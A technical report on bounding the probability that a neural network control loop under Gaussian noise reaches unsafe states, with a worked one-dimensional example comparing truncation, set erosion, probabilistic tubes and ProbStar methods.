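# Probabilistic reachability of neural network control systems under stochastic disturbances

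## A neural controller in a noisy loop and the probabilities to be bounded

Probabilistic reachability is the study of how likely a randomly disturbed system is to enter a given set of states. The set may be one to avoid, such as the positions in which a robot touches a wall, or one to reach, such as a landing pad. In a neural network control system, a neural network receives the state of the plant (the vehicle, robot or process under control) at regular intervals and returns a control input. The input moves the plant to a new state, which the network receives at the next interval. Wind, uneven ground and other influences that are not modeled in detail are represented as random noise.

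Engineers often train such controllers by reinforcement learning, which is rewarded trial and error in a simulator. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) trained networks this way to steer a small racing car through a hallway and an underwater vehicle along a pipeline. This training can produce a controller that usually works, but it does not establish how often the controller will fail. For almost all such systems, the exact failure probability cannot be computed, so the aim is to prove an upper bound on it.

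### The loop and its transition kernel

In discrete time the system obeys

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k), with u(k) = π(x(k)).

Here x(k) is the state at step k, f is the plant, π is the network and w(k) is the disturbance, a random term drawn afresh at every step, usually from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The plant and controller together form the closed loop. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the closed-loop map g(x) = f(x, π(x)), which determines the next state from the current one, up to noise. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a typical case: a robot with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a controller built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

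The running example is a loop with one state variable, small enough to follow by hand. Its plant is x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k), which drifts away from zero without control. The controller has two neurons and computes u = −0.7 ReLU(x) + 0.9 ReLU(−x). The disturbance has standard deviation 0.1, the state starts at 0, and the safe set runs from −0.5 to 0.5. For positive x, only the first neuron is active, and the loop multiplies the state by 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. For negative x, only the second is active, and the factor is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. All figures for this loop are original calculations.

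Given the present state x, the next state is Gaussian, with mean g(x) and the variance of the noise. This distribution of the next state, given the present one, is the transition kernel. Write p(y | x) for its density and pₖ for the density of the state at step k. One step later the density is

pₖ₊₁(y) = ∫ p(y | x) pₖ(x) dx,

an average of kernels, weighted by where the state may be now. This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification*, point out the difficulty with it: every kernel is a plain Gaussian, yet when the map is nonlinear the integral is intractable and the result is not Gaussian.

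In the running example, the state does not stay Gaussian. After one step from 0 it is exactly Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. The loop then multiplies positive states by 0.5 and negative states by 0.3, so the density jumps at zero from 13.3 on the left to 8.0 on the right. Fresh noise smooths out the jump, but the distribution at step 2 is still skewed, with mean 0.008. The probability that the state exceeds 0.5 is 3.9 in a million, while a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would give 2.5 in a million, about a third too low. This error would not matter for everyday filtering, but a safety claim depends on tail probabilities, and here the Gaussian fit underestimates the risk.

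### Per-step, path and reach-avoid probabilities

The density pₖ gives the per-step failure probability, the chance that the state is unsafe at one given step. For the running example it is 0.57 in a million at step 1 and 4.7 in a million at step 2. At later steps it can be bounded by comparison with a linear loop that has slope 0.5 on both sides of zero. The linear loop's state stays Gaussian, with a long-run standard deviation of 0.1/√(1 − 0.5²) = 0.115, and its long-run chance of lying above 0.5 is 7.45 in a million per step. The running example's map is nowhere below 0.5x, so under the same noise its state never falls below the linear loop's, and its long-run chance of lying above 0.5 is at least as large. The map's absolute value also never exceeds 0.5|x|. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric with a single peak, the chance of lying outside the safe set on either side is then at most the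 linear loop's, 14.9 in a million. The long-run failure probability per step is therefore between 7.45 and 14.9 in a million.

A system that crashes at step 3 has failed even if its position at step 4 is safe, so the usual quantity of interest is the path failure probability, the chance that the state is unsafe at any step up to a horizon T. The same recursion computes it if the integral runs over the safe set only, so that trajectories that leave the set are not counted again if they return. The path failure probability is then one minus the probability remaining in the safe set after T steps. It is at least the largest per-step probability and at most the sum of them. In the running example it is 5.3 in a million over two steps. Over a thousand steps, the sum guarantees only that it is at most 1.5 per cent, even though the probability at each step is no more than 0.0015 per cent.

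Published work does not always distinguish the probability of being unsafe at a single step from the probability of being unsafe at any step within the horizon. Sun and colleagues describe their goal as not reaching an unsafe configuration within a time horizon, but they define and bound the probability that the robot is unsafe exactly k steps ahead. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) defines finite-horizon safety step by step, then bounds the probability of remaining safe at all the steps together. Anyone comparing two bounds therefore has to check which event each one covers.

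Gaussian noise makes eventual failure certain in a loop like this one. From any safe state, the next disturbance has a probability of at least 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ of pushing the state out of the safe set. The probability of surviving T steps is therefore at most (1 − 5.7 × 10⁻⁷)ᵀ, which falls below one half after about 1.2 million steps and tends to zero. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) considers finite horizons because certain safety is not achievable under general unbounded noise.

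A system with bounded disturbances can sometimes stay safe forever. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) consider continuous dynamics, a compact safe set and disturbances whose possible values fill a known compact set. They prove that some initial state stays safe forever with positive probability if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, which is a set that no possible disturbance can drive the state out of. If the disturbance in the running example never exceeded 0.25 in size, the interval from −0.36 to 0.5 would be such a set. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some methods first cut off its tails.

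Many tasks have an end, and their requirement is reach-avoid, which means entering a goal set before entering an unsafe one. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) treats the probability of doing so in continuous time. In *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) consider a version without probabilities, in which every trajectory under bounded disturbances must end in the target and avoid the unsafe set. An infinite horizon makes sense even under Gaussian noise if the run ends at the goal. If the goal in the running example is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, then from any safe state the next state lands in the goal with probability at least 0.066 and outside the safe set with probability at most 0.0063. Even if both worst cases recurred at every step, the system would reach the goal before leaving the safe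 set with probability at least 0.066/(0.066 + 0.0063), or 0.91.

### Simulation and sound bounds

The obvious alternative is the Monte Carlo method, which simulates the loop many times and counts the failures. With N independent runs and a true failure probability p, the estimate has variance p(1 − p)/N, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) sets out, so its relative accuracy depends on the expected number of failures, pN. Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 10 per cent takes ten million runs. With far fewer runs, the estimate is usually zero. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) reports thirty simulations of 4,000 samples each for a failure probability of about 15 in a million, and twenty-nine of those simulations contained no failures.

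If n simulated runs contain no failure, then p is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Establishing a limit of 15 in a million this way takes 200,000 runs without a failure. For a late step of the running example, where the true probability is at least 7.45 in a million, that many runs would all avoid failure less than a quarter of the time. The comparison with the linear loop gave practically the same limit in a few lines, with no confidence level attached. That limit is a sound bound, meaning that it is proven to lie on the stated side of the true probability. Sun and colleagues call sampled guarantees "probably correct" and their own bounds "correct by design". A sound bound can also cover a whole region of initial states at once, while each simulated run starts from a single point.

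Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, argue that, for ordinary software, symbolic reasoning can settle entire regions of inputs exactly but gets stuck on complex arithmetic and loops, whereas sampling applies nearly everywhere but takes a lot of computation when failures are rare. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) says that formal methods provide guarantees that simulation cannot, but under a set of assumptions. A proof that assumes Gaussian noise, for example, guarantees nothing about a real machine whose noise is not Gaussian. Loureiro and Cunis (2026), in *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty*, object that simulation results also depend heavily on the chosen sampling distribution.

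### Bound propagation through two neurons

A sound bound requires knowing where the closed-loop map can send a whole region of states, and the network makes this difficult to determine. Bound propagation works through the network layer by layer to compute guaranteed lower and upper limits on its output over such a region.

Its simplest form is interval arithmetic. If x ranges over the safe set, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 0.5, so u lies between −0.7 × 0.5 = −0.35 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. For the network alone these limits happen to be exact. The plant adds the term 1.2x, which lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so the calculated sum lies between −0.95 and 1.05, while the true range of g is −0.15 to 0.25. The limits on the loop are too wide to be useful because the calculation can pair x = 0.5 with the control input for x = −0.5. Jafarpour and colleagues observe that bounding controller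 and plant separately treats the network as an adversary and misses its beneficial interaction with the plant. The same loss occurs inside larger networks. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) traces it to single neurons, where an interval discards the relation between a ReLU's input and its output. In a toy network in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), intervals give −56 to 32 where the exact range is −33.0 to 18.89.

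Linear relaxation keeps the relation by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the rule. If the input z ranges from l < 0 to h > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

Over the safe set the upper lines are 0.5x + 0.25 for the first neuron and −0.5x + 0.25 for the second. To bound g from above, take the lower line wherever a neuron's weight is negative and the upper line wherever it is positive:

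g(x) ≤ 1.2x − 0.7αx + 0.9(−0.5x + 0.25) = (0.75 − 0.7α)x + 0.225.

With α = 1 the right-hand side is at most 0.25, the exact maximum. Similarly, the lower bound with slope β for the second neuron is (0.85 − 0.9β)x − 0.175, which is constant at −0.175 when β = 0.944. The table shows that the bounds depend a good deal on the free slopes. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the standard CROWN algorithm, which sets these slopes by a rule of thumb, from α-CROWN, which optimises them.

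| Way of bounding g over the safe set | Lower limit | Upper limit | Implied limit on failure at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact range | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.62% |
| Intervals, network and plant separately | −0.95 | 1.05 | practically 100% |
| Linear relaxation, α = β = 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 84% |
| Linear relaxation, slopes optimised | −0.175 | 0.25 | 0.62% |

If the limits are still too wide, one can split the region. Splitting the safe set at zero gives two halves on which neither neuron switches, so the linear bounds become exact on both. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with repeated splitting of this kind. It won the field's annual competition in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

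The last column of the table turns limits on g into a probability by placing the mean of the next state at the worst permitted point and adding the noise. Even the exact range of g gives 0.62 per cent, about four hundred times the 14.9 in a million found earlier. The gap arises because the calculation assumes that the state is at 0.5, the edge of the safe set, when it is almost always near zero. A tight bound on the probability therefore requires keeping track of where in the safe set the state is likely to be, as well as good bounds on the network.

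### Controllers and learned models of the plant

In the running example, the plant is known and the network steers it, but several of the methods first appeared for networks used as learned models of the plant itself. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) bounds the probability that the system x(k+1) = network(x(k)) + noise stays safe over N steps. The paper remarks that this network may itself be a learned plant model joined to a neural controller, which makes the system a closed loop. The proof needs a pair of linear functions that enclose the map on each region of the state space, and it does not depend on where the map came from.

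For the running example, the translation is exact. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the closed-loop map is g(x) = 0.5 ReLU(x) − 0.3 ReLU(−x), which is also a network with two neurons. Interval arithmetic on this form gives the true range, −0.15 to 0.25, whereas on the original form it gave −0.95 to 1.05. A nonlinear plant usually can't be combined with its controller this simply. In that case, Li and colleagues give the verifier the plant's formula and the network as one computation graph, a chain of elementary operations. The verifier propagates linear bounds through this graph as it would through a single network.

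A learned plant model does change what the guarantee covers. The bound then holds for the learned model rather than for given equations, and a separate argument must account for the difference between that model and the machine.

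## Cutting off the tails of Gaussian noise

Worst-case reachability computes every state that a system can reach under bounded disturbances. It gives no useful answer for Gaussian noise, because a large enough disturbance can push the state anywhere. Truncation avoids this problem by verifying the closed loop only for disturbances inside a bounded set. The probability that a disturbance ever falls outside the set is then added to the bound on the probability of failure.

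### Truncation followed by worst-case reachability

Gleason, Vinod and Oishi (2018), in *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube*, prove a general version of this argument for discrete-time systems, without neural networks. For a loop whose controller is already fixed, it runs as follows. Choose a bounded set E of disturbances, and compute all the states that the loop can reach within T steps while every disturbance stays in E. If none of those states is unsafe, a run can fail only when at least one of its T disturbances lands outside E. Write p for the tail mass, the probability that a single disturbance does so. Then

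path failure probability ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ ≤ Tp.

The middle expression is the product bound, which requires independent disturbances. The union bound on the right is slightly weaker but doesn't require independence. Gleason and colleagues instead first fix the required probability of safety, α, and then choose E so that a disturbance lies in it with probability α^(1/T).

In the running example (figures are original calculations), let E be the interval from −0.25 to 0.25, which extends 2.5 standard deviations on each side of zero. Starting from 0, the state lies between −0.25 and 0.25 after one step, between −0.325 and 0.375 after two, and between −0.348 and 0.438 after three. It never leaves the interval from −0.36 to 0.5, the robust invariant set given earlier for this noise limit, so the loop stays safe forever under the truncated noise. The tail mass is 0.0124 per step, so the product bound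 on the probability of failure is 0.117 for 10 steps and 0.71 for 100. The union bound is 0.124 for 10 steps and 1.24 for 100, and the latter is uninformative because it exceeds 1.

E does not have to be symmetric. The running example's controller corrects negative states more strongly than positive ones, so the loop tolerates disturbances down to −0.35. With E from −0.35 to 0.25, the tail mass falls to 0.0064, and the bounds fall to 0.063 for 10 steps and 0.48 for 100. Gleason and colleagues run the calculation with several choices of E and certify every initial state that passes for at least one of these choices.

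For a neural network control loop, bound propagation computes the reachable states, and loose bounds on the network leave less room for noise. When intervals bound the plant and the network separately, the computed range of the next state is already −0.95 to 1.05 before any noise is added. We then cannot show that the loop stays in the safe set for any choice of E. Probabilistic star sets also start from truncated Gaussian variables, but they track probabilities inside the truncated region instead of assuming the worst case there.

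### Why the bound is loose

The per-step limits from the comparison with a linear loop add up to at most 149 in a million over ten steps. The truncation bound of 0.117 is nearly 800 times larger. Part of the gap comes from one line of the proof, which splits the probability of safety into two terms:

P(safe) = P(safe and all disturbances in E) + P(safe and some disturbance outside E).

The proof drops the second term, which is equivalent to counting every run with a large disturbance as a failure. But more than 99.8 per cent of the ten-step runs that contain a disturbance beyond 0.25 stay safe. For example, a disturbance of 0.3 when the state is at 0 moves it only to 0.3, which is well inside the safe set.

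The rest of the gap comes from the worst-case analysis inside E. The state gets close to 0.5 only if one disturbance after another is close to 0.25, and the analysis does not account for how rarely that happens. This prevents the use of a larger E, which would leave a smaller tail mass.

Truncation works much better when the noise is small compared with the safe set. If the standard deviation in the running example were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the same E would cover five standard deviations, and the bound for 100 steps would drop from 0.71 to 0.00006.

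### Noise in several dimensions and over longer horizons

For an n-dimensional Gaussian disturbance with mean zero and covariance Σ, the smallest set with a given probability is an ellipsoid, wᵀΣ⁻¹w ≤ R². The left side has a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, so R² is a quantile of that distribution. For n = 2, R = √(2 log(1/p)), where p is the probability outside the ellipsoid. An ellipsoid that holds 99 per cent of the mass has a radius of 2.58 standard deviations for n = 1, 3.03 for n = 2 and 4.82 for n = 10. The radius increases because the squared length of the noise, measured in standard deviations, is n on average, so a typical disturbance in ten dimensions is about three standard deviations long.

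The horizon matters less for the radius. Suppose that the total risk over T steps may be at most δ. By the union bound, each step may then have a tail mass of δ/T. In one dimension the mass beyond R standard deviations is at most exp(−R²/2), so

R = √(2 log(T/δ))

is always enough, and it grows only like the square root of log T. The exact radius for a total risk of 1 per cent is 3.29 standard deviations for 10 steps, 3.89 for 100 and 4.89 for 10,000. In ten dimensions, going from one step to 100 raises it from 4.82 to 5.96.

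The failure bound is much worse when the truncation radius can't grow. In the running example, symmetric noise limits above 0.25 eventually let the state leave the safe set, so the tail mass stays at 0.0124 per step however long the run is. The failure bound then rises almost in proportion to T until it nears one. Certifying a total risk of 1 per cent over 100 steps would require truncation at 3.89 standard deviations and a safe set that extends to about 0.78, but the safe set in the example ends at 0.5.

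### Set erosion

*Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) bounds the accumulated effect of the noise instead of each disturbance. It compares every noisy run with the noise-free run from the same initial state. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the two is at most r(t) at every step t up to T. If the noise-free run stays at least r(t) away from the unsafe states, the noisy run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The method is called set erosion because it removes a layer of thickness r(t) from the edge of the safe set. The remaining problem has no Gaussian noise, so any worst-case method can handle it.

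The bound on the distance assumes that the noise-free map has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L. It also assumes that the noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, meaning that if w is the noise's component in any direction, the average of exp(λw) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ. Zero-mean Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ meets this condition, and so does any bounded zero-mean noise for a large enough σ.

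In one dimension the proof is short. Let D(t) be the difference between the noisy and the noise-free state. One step multiplies |D| by at most L and then adds noise, so

E[cosh(λD(t+1))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) · E[cosh(λL·D(t))].

Repeating this from D(0) = 0 gives E[cosh(λD(t))] ≤ exp(λ²Ψ(t)/2), where

Ψ(t) = σ²(1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L^(2(t−1))).

Since cosh(λr) is at least exp(λr)/2, Markov's inequality with λ = r/Ψ(t) yields

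P(|D(t)| > r) ≤ 2 exp(−r²/(2Ψ(t))).

A union bound over the T steps completes the argument. In n dimensions Liu and colleagues average exp(λ⟨ℓ, D⟩) over all unit directions ℓ, which plays the part of the cosh, and obtain

r(t) = √(Ψ(t)·(ε₁n + ε₂ log(T/δ))).

The constants ε₁ and ε₂ can be 2 log 2 and 2 in one dimension.

In the running example, L is 0.5, and the noise-free run from 0 stays at 0, so r may be as large as 0.5. The long-run value of Ψ is 0.0133, and the chance of leaving the safe set at any one step is at most 170 in a million. The table compares the resulting bounds on the path failure probability.

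| Method | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation, noise within ±0.25 | 0.117 | 0.71 | practically 1 |
| Truncation, noise from −0.35 to 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.48 | 0.998 |
| Set erosion | 0.0017 | 0.017 | 0.17 |
| Sum of per-step limits from the linear loop | 0.00015 | 0.0015 | 0.015 |

Set erosion gives a smaller deviation bound than worst-case analysis because it adds variances, so its bound grows with the square root of 1 + L² + L⁴ + …. Worst-case analysis adds the largest disturbances as if they all pushed the same way, so its bound grows with 1 + L + L² + …. Over a long run with L below 1 and the same limit on each disturbance, the worst-case bound is larger by a factor of √((1 + L)/(1 − L)), which is only 1.7 for L = 0.5 but 14 for L = 0.99. The remaining factor of about 11 between the last two rows arises because the exponential bound is weaker than the exact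 Gaussian tail.

Liu and colleagues test the method on a scalar system with factor 0.99 and noise variance 0.001. Over 100 and 200 steps, their bound is close to the result of three million simulated runs and well below the best earlier bound they know of. For 100 steps and δ = 0.001, a calculation made for this report from their formulas shows that set erosion needs a safe interval of ±1.03, while truncation with worst-case analysis needs ±9.9.

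Their second test is a unicycle that drives past three obstacles under a hand-designed feedback law, with δ = 0.0001. A program that searches for barrier functions verifies the noise-free motion in the eroded space, and 20,000 simulated runs all avoid the obstacles. The bound allows at most two expected failures in that many runs, so the simulation is consistent with the bound but is a weak test of it. The proof also depends on a Lipschitz constant that a separate method has to estimate.

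### Probabilistic tubes

The union bound over steps adds the log T term to r(t), and it cannot be used in continuous time because there are infinitely many instants. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) addresses both problems. A probabilistic tube is the region within distance r(t) of the noise-free path, with r(t) chosen so that the whole noisy path stays inside with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses a martingale inequality, which bounds the largest deviation over the whole path at once.

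When L = 1, the radius is σ√(T(ε₁n + ε₂ log(1/δ))), and it covers the entire path as well as the last step. For a scalar system with T = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, this radius is about 28 per cent smaller than the one from the union bound.

For loops with L below 1, the martingale bound alone is very wide early in the run. The newer method therefore divides the horizon into short windows, applies the martingale bound within each window and joins the windows with a union bound. In tests, the best window is 19 steps for L = 0.9999 but a single step for L = 0.99. Single-step windows reproduce the 2024 bound, so the newer method does not improve the bound for the running example, where L = 0.5.

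The tubes improve more on older deviation bounds. Bounds based on the mean squared deviation and Markov's inequality grow like √(1/δ), whereas the tubes grow like √(log(1/δ)). For δ = 0.002 these factors are 22 and 2.5. Liu and colleagues compare the two on three masses joined by springs and dampers, a system with six state variables. They use predictive control, in which a program repeatedly plans the next few inputs. With the older bound, the program finds no admissible plan for any δ below 0.04. With the tube, it works at δ = 0.002, and all 3,000 simulated runs satisfy the constraints. Liu and colleagues also certify a unicycle in continuous time at 99.9 per cent, using computed reachable sets of the noise-free motion.

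### Where a neural controller enters

None of these experiments uses a neural controller. A network would affect the proof only through the constant L and the verification of the noise-free loop, which bound propagation can handle.

The tube's width depends on whether L describes the plant alone or the closed loop. Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, show that L is the plant's constant in their scheme, because the planner computes an input from the noisy state and applies the same input to the noise-free copy, so the feedback does not reduce the difference between the two. With the plant's constant of 1.2 in the running example, √Ψ would be 0.92 after ten steps, and the tube would be far wider than the safe set.

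In an ordinary feedback loop, a neural controller chooses its control input based on the current state. It can therefore return different inputs on the noisy and noise-free paths, which can pull the two paths together. The closed-loop Lipschitz constant then applies, which is 0.5 in the running example. For plants with a large Lipschitz constant, Liu and colleagues mention the option of first adding a feedback law and then bounding the constant of the combined system on part of the state space.

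Finding that constant for a network poses the same problem as finding its output range. The plant's slope is 1.2, and the network's steepest slope has magnitude 0.9. Bounding them separately gives L = 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, so the tube grows exponentially. Getting L = 0.5 requires bounding the slope of the plant and network together. Even an exact constant can exceed 1 for a stable loop, because a single step may stretch some distances before later steps shrink them. A tube computed with one constant for all steps then widens exponentially, although the real deviations do not.

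### Recent methods for linear systems

Some noise has both a bounded part and a Gaussian part. A probabilistic zonotope describes both as the sum of a centre, fixed vectors multiplied by unknown numbers between −1 and 1, and further vectors multiplied by independent standard Gaussian variables. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (Modares, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these sets for linear systems whose matrices are unknown and must be inferred from recorded data.

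For propagation, they truncate the Gaussian part to a box. With n Gaussian coordinates and confidence 1 − δ, the box extends √2·erf⁻¹((1 − δ)^(1/n)) standard deviations from the centre in each coordinate, where erf is the error function. At 99 per cent confidence, this is 2.81 for n = 2 and 3.29 for n = 10. The ten-dimensional box is narrower along each axis than the chi-square ellipsoid, but its corners lie 10.4 standard deviations from the centre and its volume is about nine times the ellipsoid's. But boxes are easier to compute with. In tests by Gleason and colleagues on small systems, computing with a box took about half as long as with a polytope approximating the ellipsoid.

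The probability calculation is the same as before, with an extra term for the chance that the inferred set of models misses the true one. For k steps, Modares and colleagues guarantee containment with probability (1 − δ)^(k+1) if the events are independent. They infer the model and the refined disturbance set from the same data, so for their main algorithm they use the union bound, which gives 1 − (k + 1)δ. With δ = 0.001, as in their two-dimensional example, this is 0.995 for the four steps they plot, 0.899 for 100 steps and zero for 999. The paper's improvement is in the size of the reachable sets, which shrink because the data rule out some models and disturbances.

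The method assumes the set of possible control inputs at each step is known. For a neural controller, a verifier could compute the range of the network's outputs over the current reachable set. The result would be sound but would again lose the relation between the state and the input.

*Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise* (Moussa, Ito and Ishii, 2026) treats the system x(k+1) = A(k)x(k) + w(k) without truncating the additive noise w(k), which may be unbounded. The matrix A(k) is random but bounded. Like set erosion, the method propagates a bound on exponential averages of the state. The sub-Gaussian version assumes the worst matrix at every step. The sub-exponential version uses the average effect of the matrices, but its bound on exponential averages holds only for small λ, so its margin grows like log(1/δ)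 instead of √(log(1/δ)).

Neither version is always better. At step 9 of a three-state example, the sub-Gaussian margin is tighter for δ below about 0.0045, and the other is tighter above that. Both can be much tighter than the margin from Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance and requires 31.6 standard deviations at δ = 0.001. The guarantee of Moussa and colleagues holds for each step separately, so a guarantee for a whole path of T steps needs δ/T in place of δ.

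This framework does not directly cover neural controllers, because the proof requires A(k) to be independent of the state, and a ReLU controller switches between linear pieces depending on the state. In the running example, the factor is 0.5 or 0.3 depending on the sign of x, so treating it as an independent random factor would be unsound.

### Alternatives to truncation

Some Gaussian-mixture methods keep the whole Gaussian and assign all the mass beyond a bounded region to a single outer region. Interval Markov chains also keep the whole Gaussian, but assign this mass to an unsafe sink state. Some certificate methods integrate over the unbounded noise exactly when they compute an expected value at the next step.

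## Probabilistic star sets

A probabilistic star set, or ProbStar, is a set of states with a probability distribution over it, whereas worst-case analysis uses only the set. A ProbStar can pass through a ReLU network without approximation.

### How a ProbStar passes through the loop

A ProbStar consists of the points

x = c + Vα, where α ~ N(μ, Σ) and Cα ≤ d.

The vector c is the centre, and the columns of the generator matrix V are the directions in which x can vary. The latent variables α are Gaussian, and the linear constraints Cα ≤ d confine them to a polytope. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines the probability of the set as P(Cα ≤ d). Ordinary star sets lack only the distribution, so they can show that an unsafe state is reachable but not how likely the system is to reach it.

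An affine layer y = Wx + b changes the centre to Wc + b and the generators to WV. It does not change the polytope, the distribution of α, or the probability.

A ReLU acts on one coordinate at a time. In a ProbStar, that coordinate is xᵢ = cᵢ + vᵢα, where vᵢ is the matching row of V. If xᵢ has the same sign over the whole polytope, the ReLU either leaves it unchanged or sets it to zero. Otherwise the ProbStar splits in two. One part gains the constraint cᵢ + vᵢα ≥ 0 and keeps xᵢ as it is. The other gains the constraint cᵢ + vᵢα ≤ 0, and its cᵢ and vᵢ are set to zero. The polytopes of the two parts share only a face, which has probability zero, so the probabilities of the parts add up to that of the original set.

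After the last layer, the control input on each part is also an affine function of α, say u = c_u + V_u α. A linear plant then gives

Ax + Bu = (Ac + Bc_u) + (AV + BV_u)α.

The state and the input depend on the same α, so the calculation preserves the relation between them, which interval arithmetic loses. A disturbance adds a term Lβ, where β is a vector of new standard Gaussian variables and LLᵀ is the covariance of the noise. The result is again a ProbStar, with more latent variables, but it would not have this form if the plant were nonlinear.

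### Two steps of the running example

In the running example (figures are again original calculations), the state after one step from 0 is x(1) = 0.1α₁. Only one neuron is active for each sign of α₁, so the second step gives

- x(2) = 0.05α₁ + 0.1α₂ if α₁ ≥ 0,
- x(2) = 0.03α₁ + 0.1α₂ if α₁ ≤ 0.

The noise values that take the state above 0.5 therefore form two polytopes in the plane of α₁ and α₂:

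- α₁ ≥ 0 and 0.5α₁ + α₂ > 5,
- α₁ ≤ 0 and 0.3α₁ + α₂ > 5.

The first polytope has a probability of 3.83 in a million and the second 0.06 in a million, which add up to the 3.9 in a million found earlier by integrating the density. The first polytope's closest point to the origin is α₁ = 2, α₂ = 4, so the most likely way to end above 0.5 is a disturbance of 0.2 followed by one of 0.4. Two more polytopes cover the states below −0.5 and contribute 0.8 in a million.

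The only error in this calculation comes from the numerical integral over each polytope. The calculation is not conservative, because it neither assumes a worst case nor discards any tail of the distribution.

### Growth in the number of sets

At the third step, each of the two sets splits again according to the sign of x(2). Step k has 2^(k−1) sets, each a polytope in k dimensions. There are 512 sets at step 10 and more than 10²⁹ at step 100. None is empty, because Gaussian noise allows every sequence of signs. Larger controllers can produce far more sets, since each neuron that switches inside a set may split it.

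*StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, describes a 2025 tool that limits this growth by filtering out any intermediate set whose probability falls below a chosen threshold. The total probability of the remaining unsafe sets gives a lower bound on the probability of a violation. The upper bound adds the probability of all the dropped sets, as if every one were unsafe. The result is an interval instead of a single number, but it is usually much faster to compute.

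Dropping low-probability sets works poorly for rare failures in a noisy loop. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, a single dropped set can add almost 10 in a million to the upper limit, but the running example's total failure probability at step 2 is only 4.7 in a million. By step 18 there are 131,072 sets, and their average probability is below the threshold. The dropped probability is never recovered, so over a long run the interval widens until it covers the full range from 0 to 1.

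### Random starts and fresh noise

The published tool, as described in its papers, works with a random initial state but not with new noise at each step, so the two-step calculation above extends the published method. ProbStars were introduced in 2023 for standalone networks, with a truncated Gaussian as the random input. For control loops, Tran and colleagues start with a random set of initial states and then apply a linear plant and a network, both deterministic.

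The difference affects run time. If the running example had a random start and no later noise, two sets would be enough for any horizon, because the loop never changes the sign of the state. The published run times are therefore of little use for predicting how long the analysis would take for a loop with noise at every step.

Users could get around the restriction by including all future disturbances in the initial state. The enlarged state holds x and a queue of T random numbers. At each step, the plant adds the first number to x and moves the others forward. This operation is linear, and the controller still reads only x. The noisy loop becomes a deterministic one with a random initial state, but this does not reduce the growth in the number of sets.

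StarV's probability computation is also limited to piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU and leaky ReLU, and to linear plants. Without a network there are no splits, so the tool scales well. Tran and colleagues use it to verify nine linear systems with up to 10,000 dimensions.

### ProbStar temporal logic

Path failure probabilities and requirements such as "the distance never stays unsafe for long" both concern several steps at once. ProbStar temporal logic expresses such requirements as formulas. Its basic statements are linear inequalities on the state at a given step. The user combines these with "not", "and", "next", "always" and "eventually", the last two over a bounded range of steps.

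The calculation relies on the states at all steps being functions of the same latent variables, α. An inequality on the state at any step is therefore a linear constraint on α. "And" intersects two polytopes, "always" intersects polytopes across a range of steps, and "eventually" takes their union. The formula becomes a union of polytopes S₁, …, Sₙ, and it holds when α lies in at least one of them.

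These polytopes can overlap, so their probabilities do not simply add. Tran uses inclusion–exclusion:

P(S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ) = Σ P(Sᵢ) − Σ P(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ) + Σ P(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ ∩ Sₖ) − …

In the running example, the chance of being unsafe at both of the first two steps is 0.002 in a million. Subtracting it from the sum of the two per-step probabilities gives the path failure probability found earlier, 5.3 in a million.

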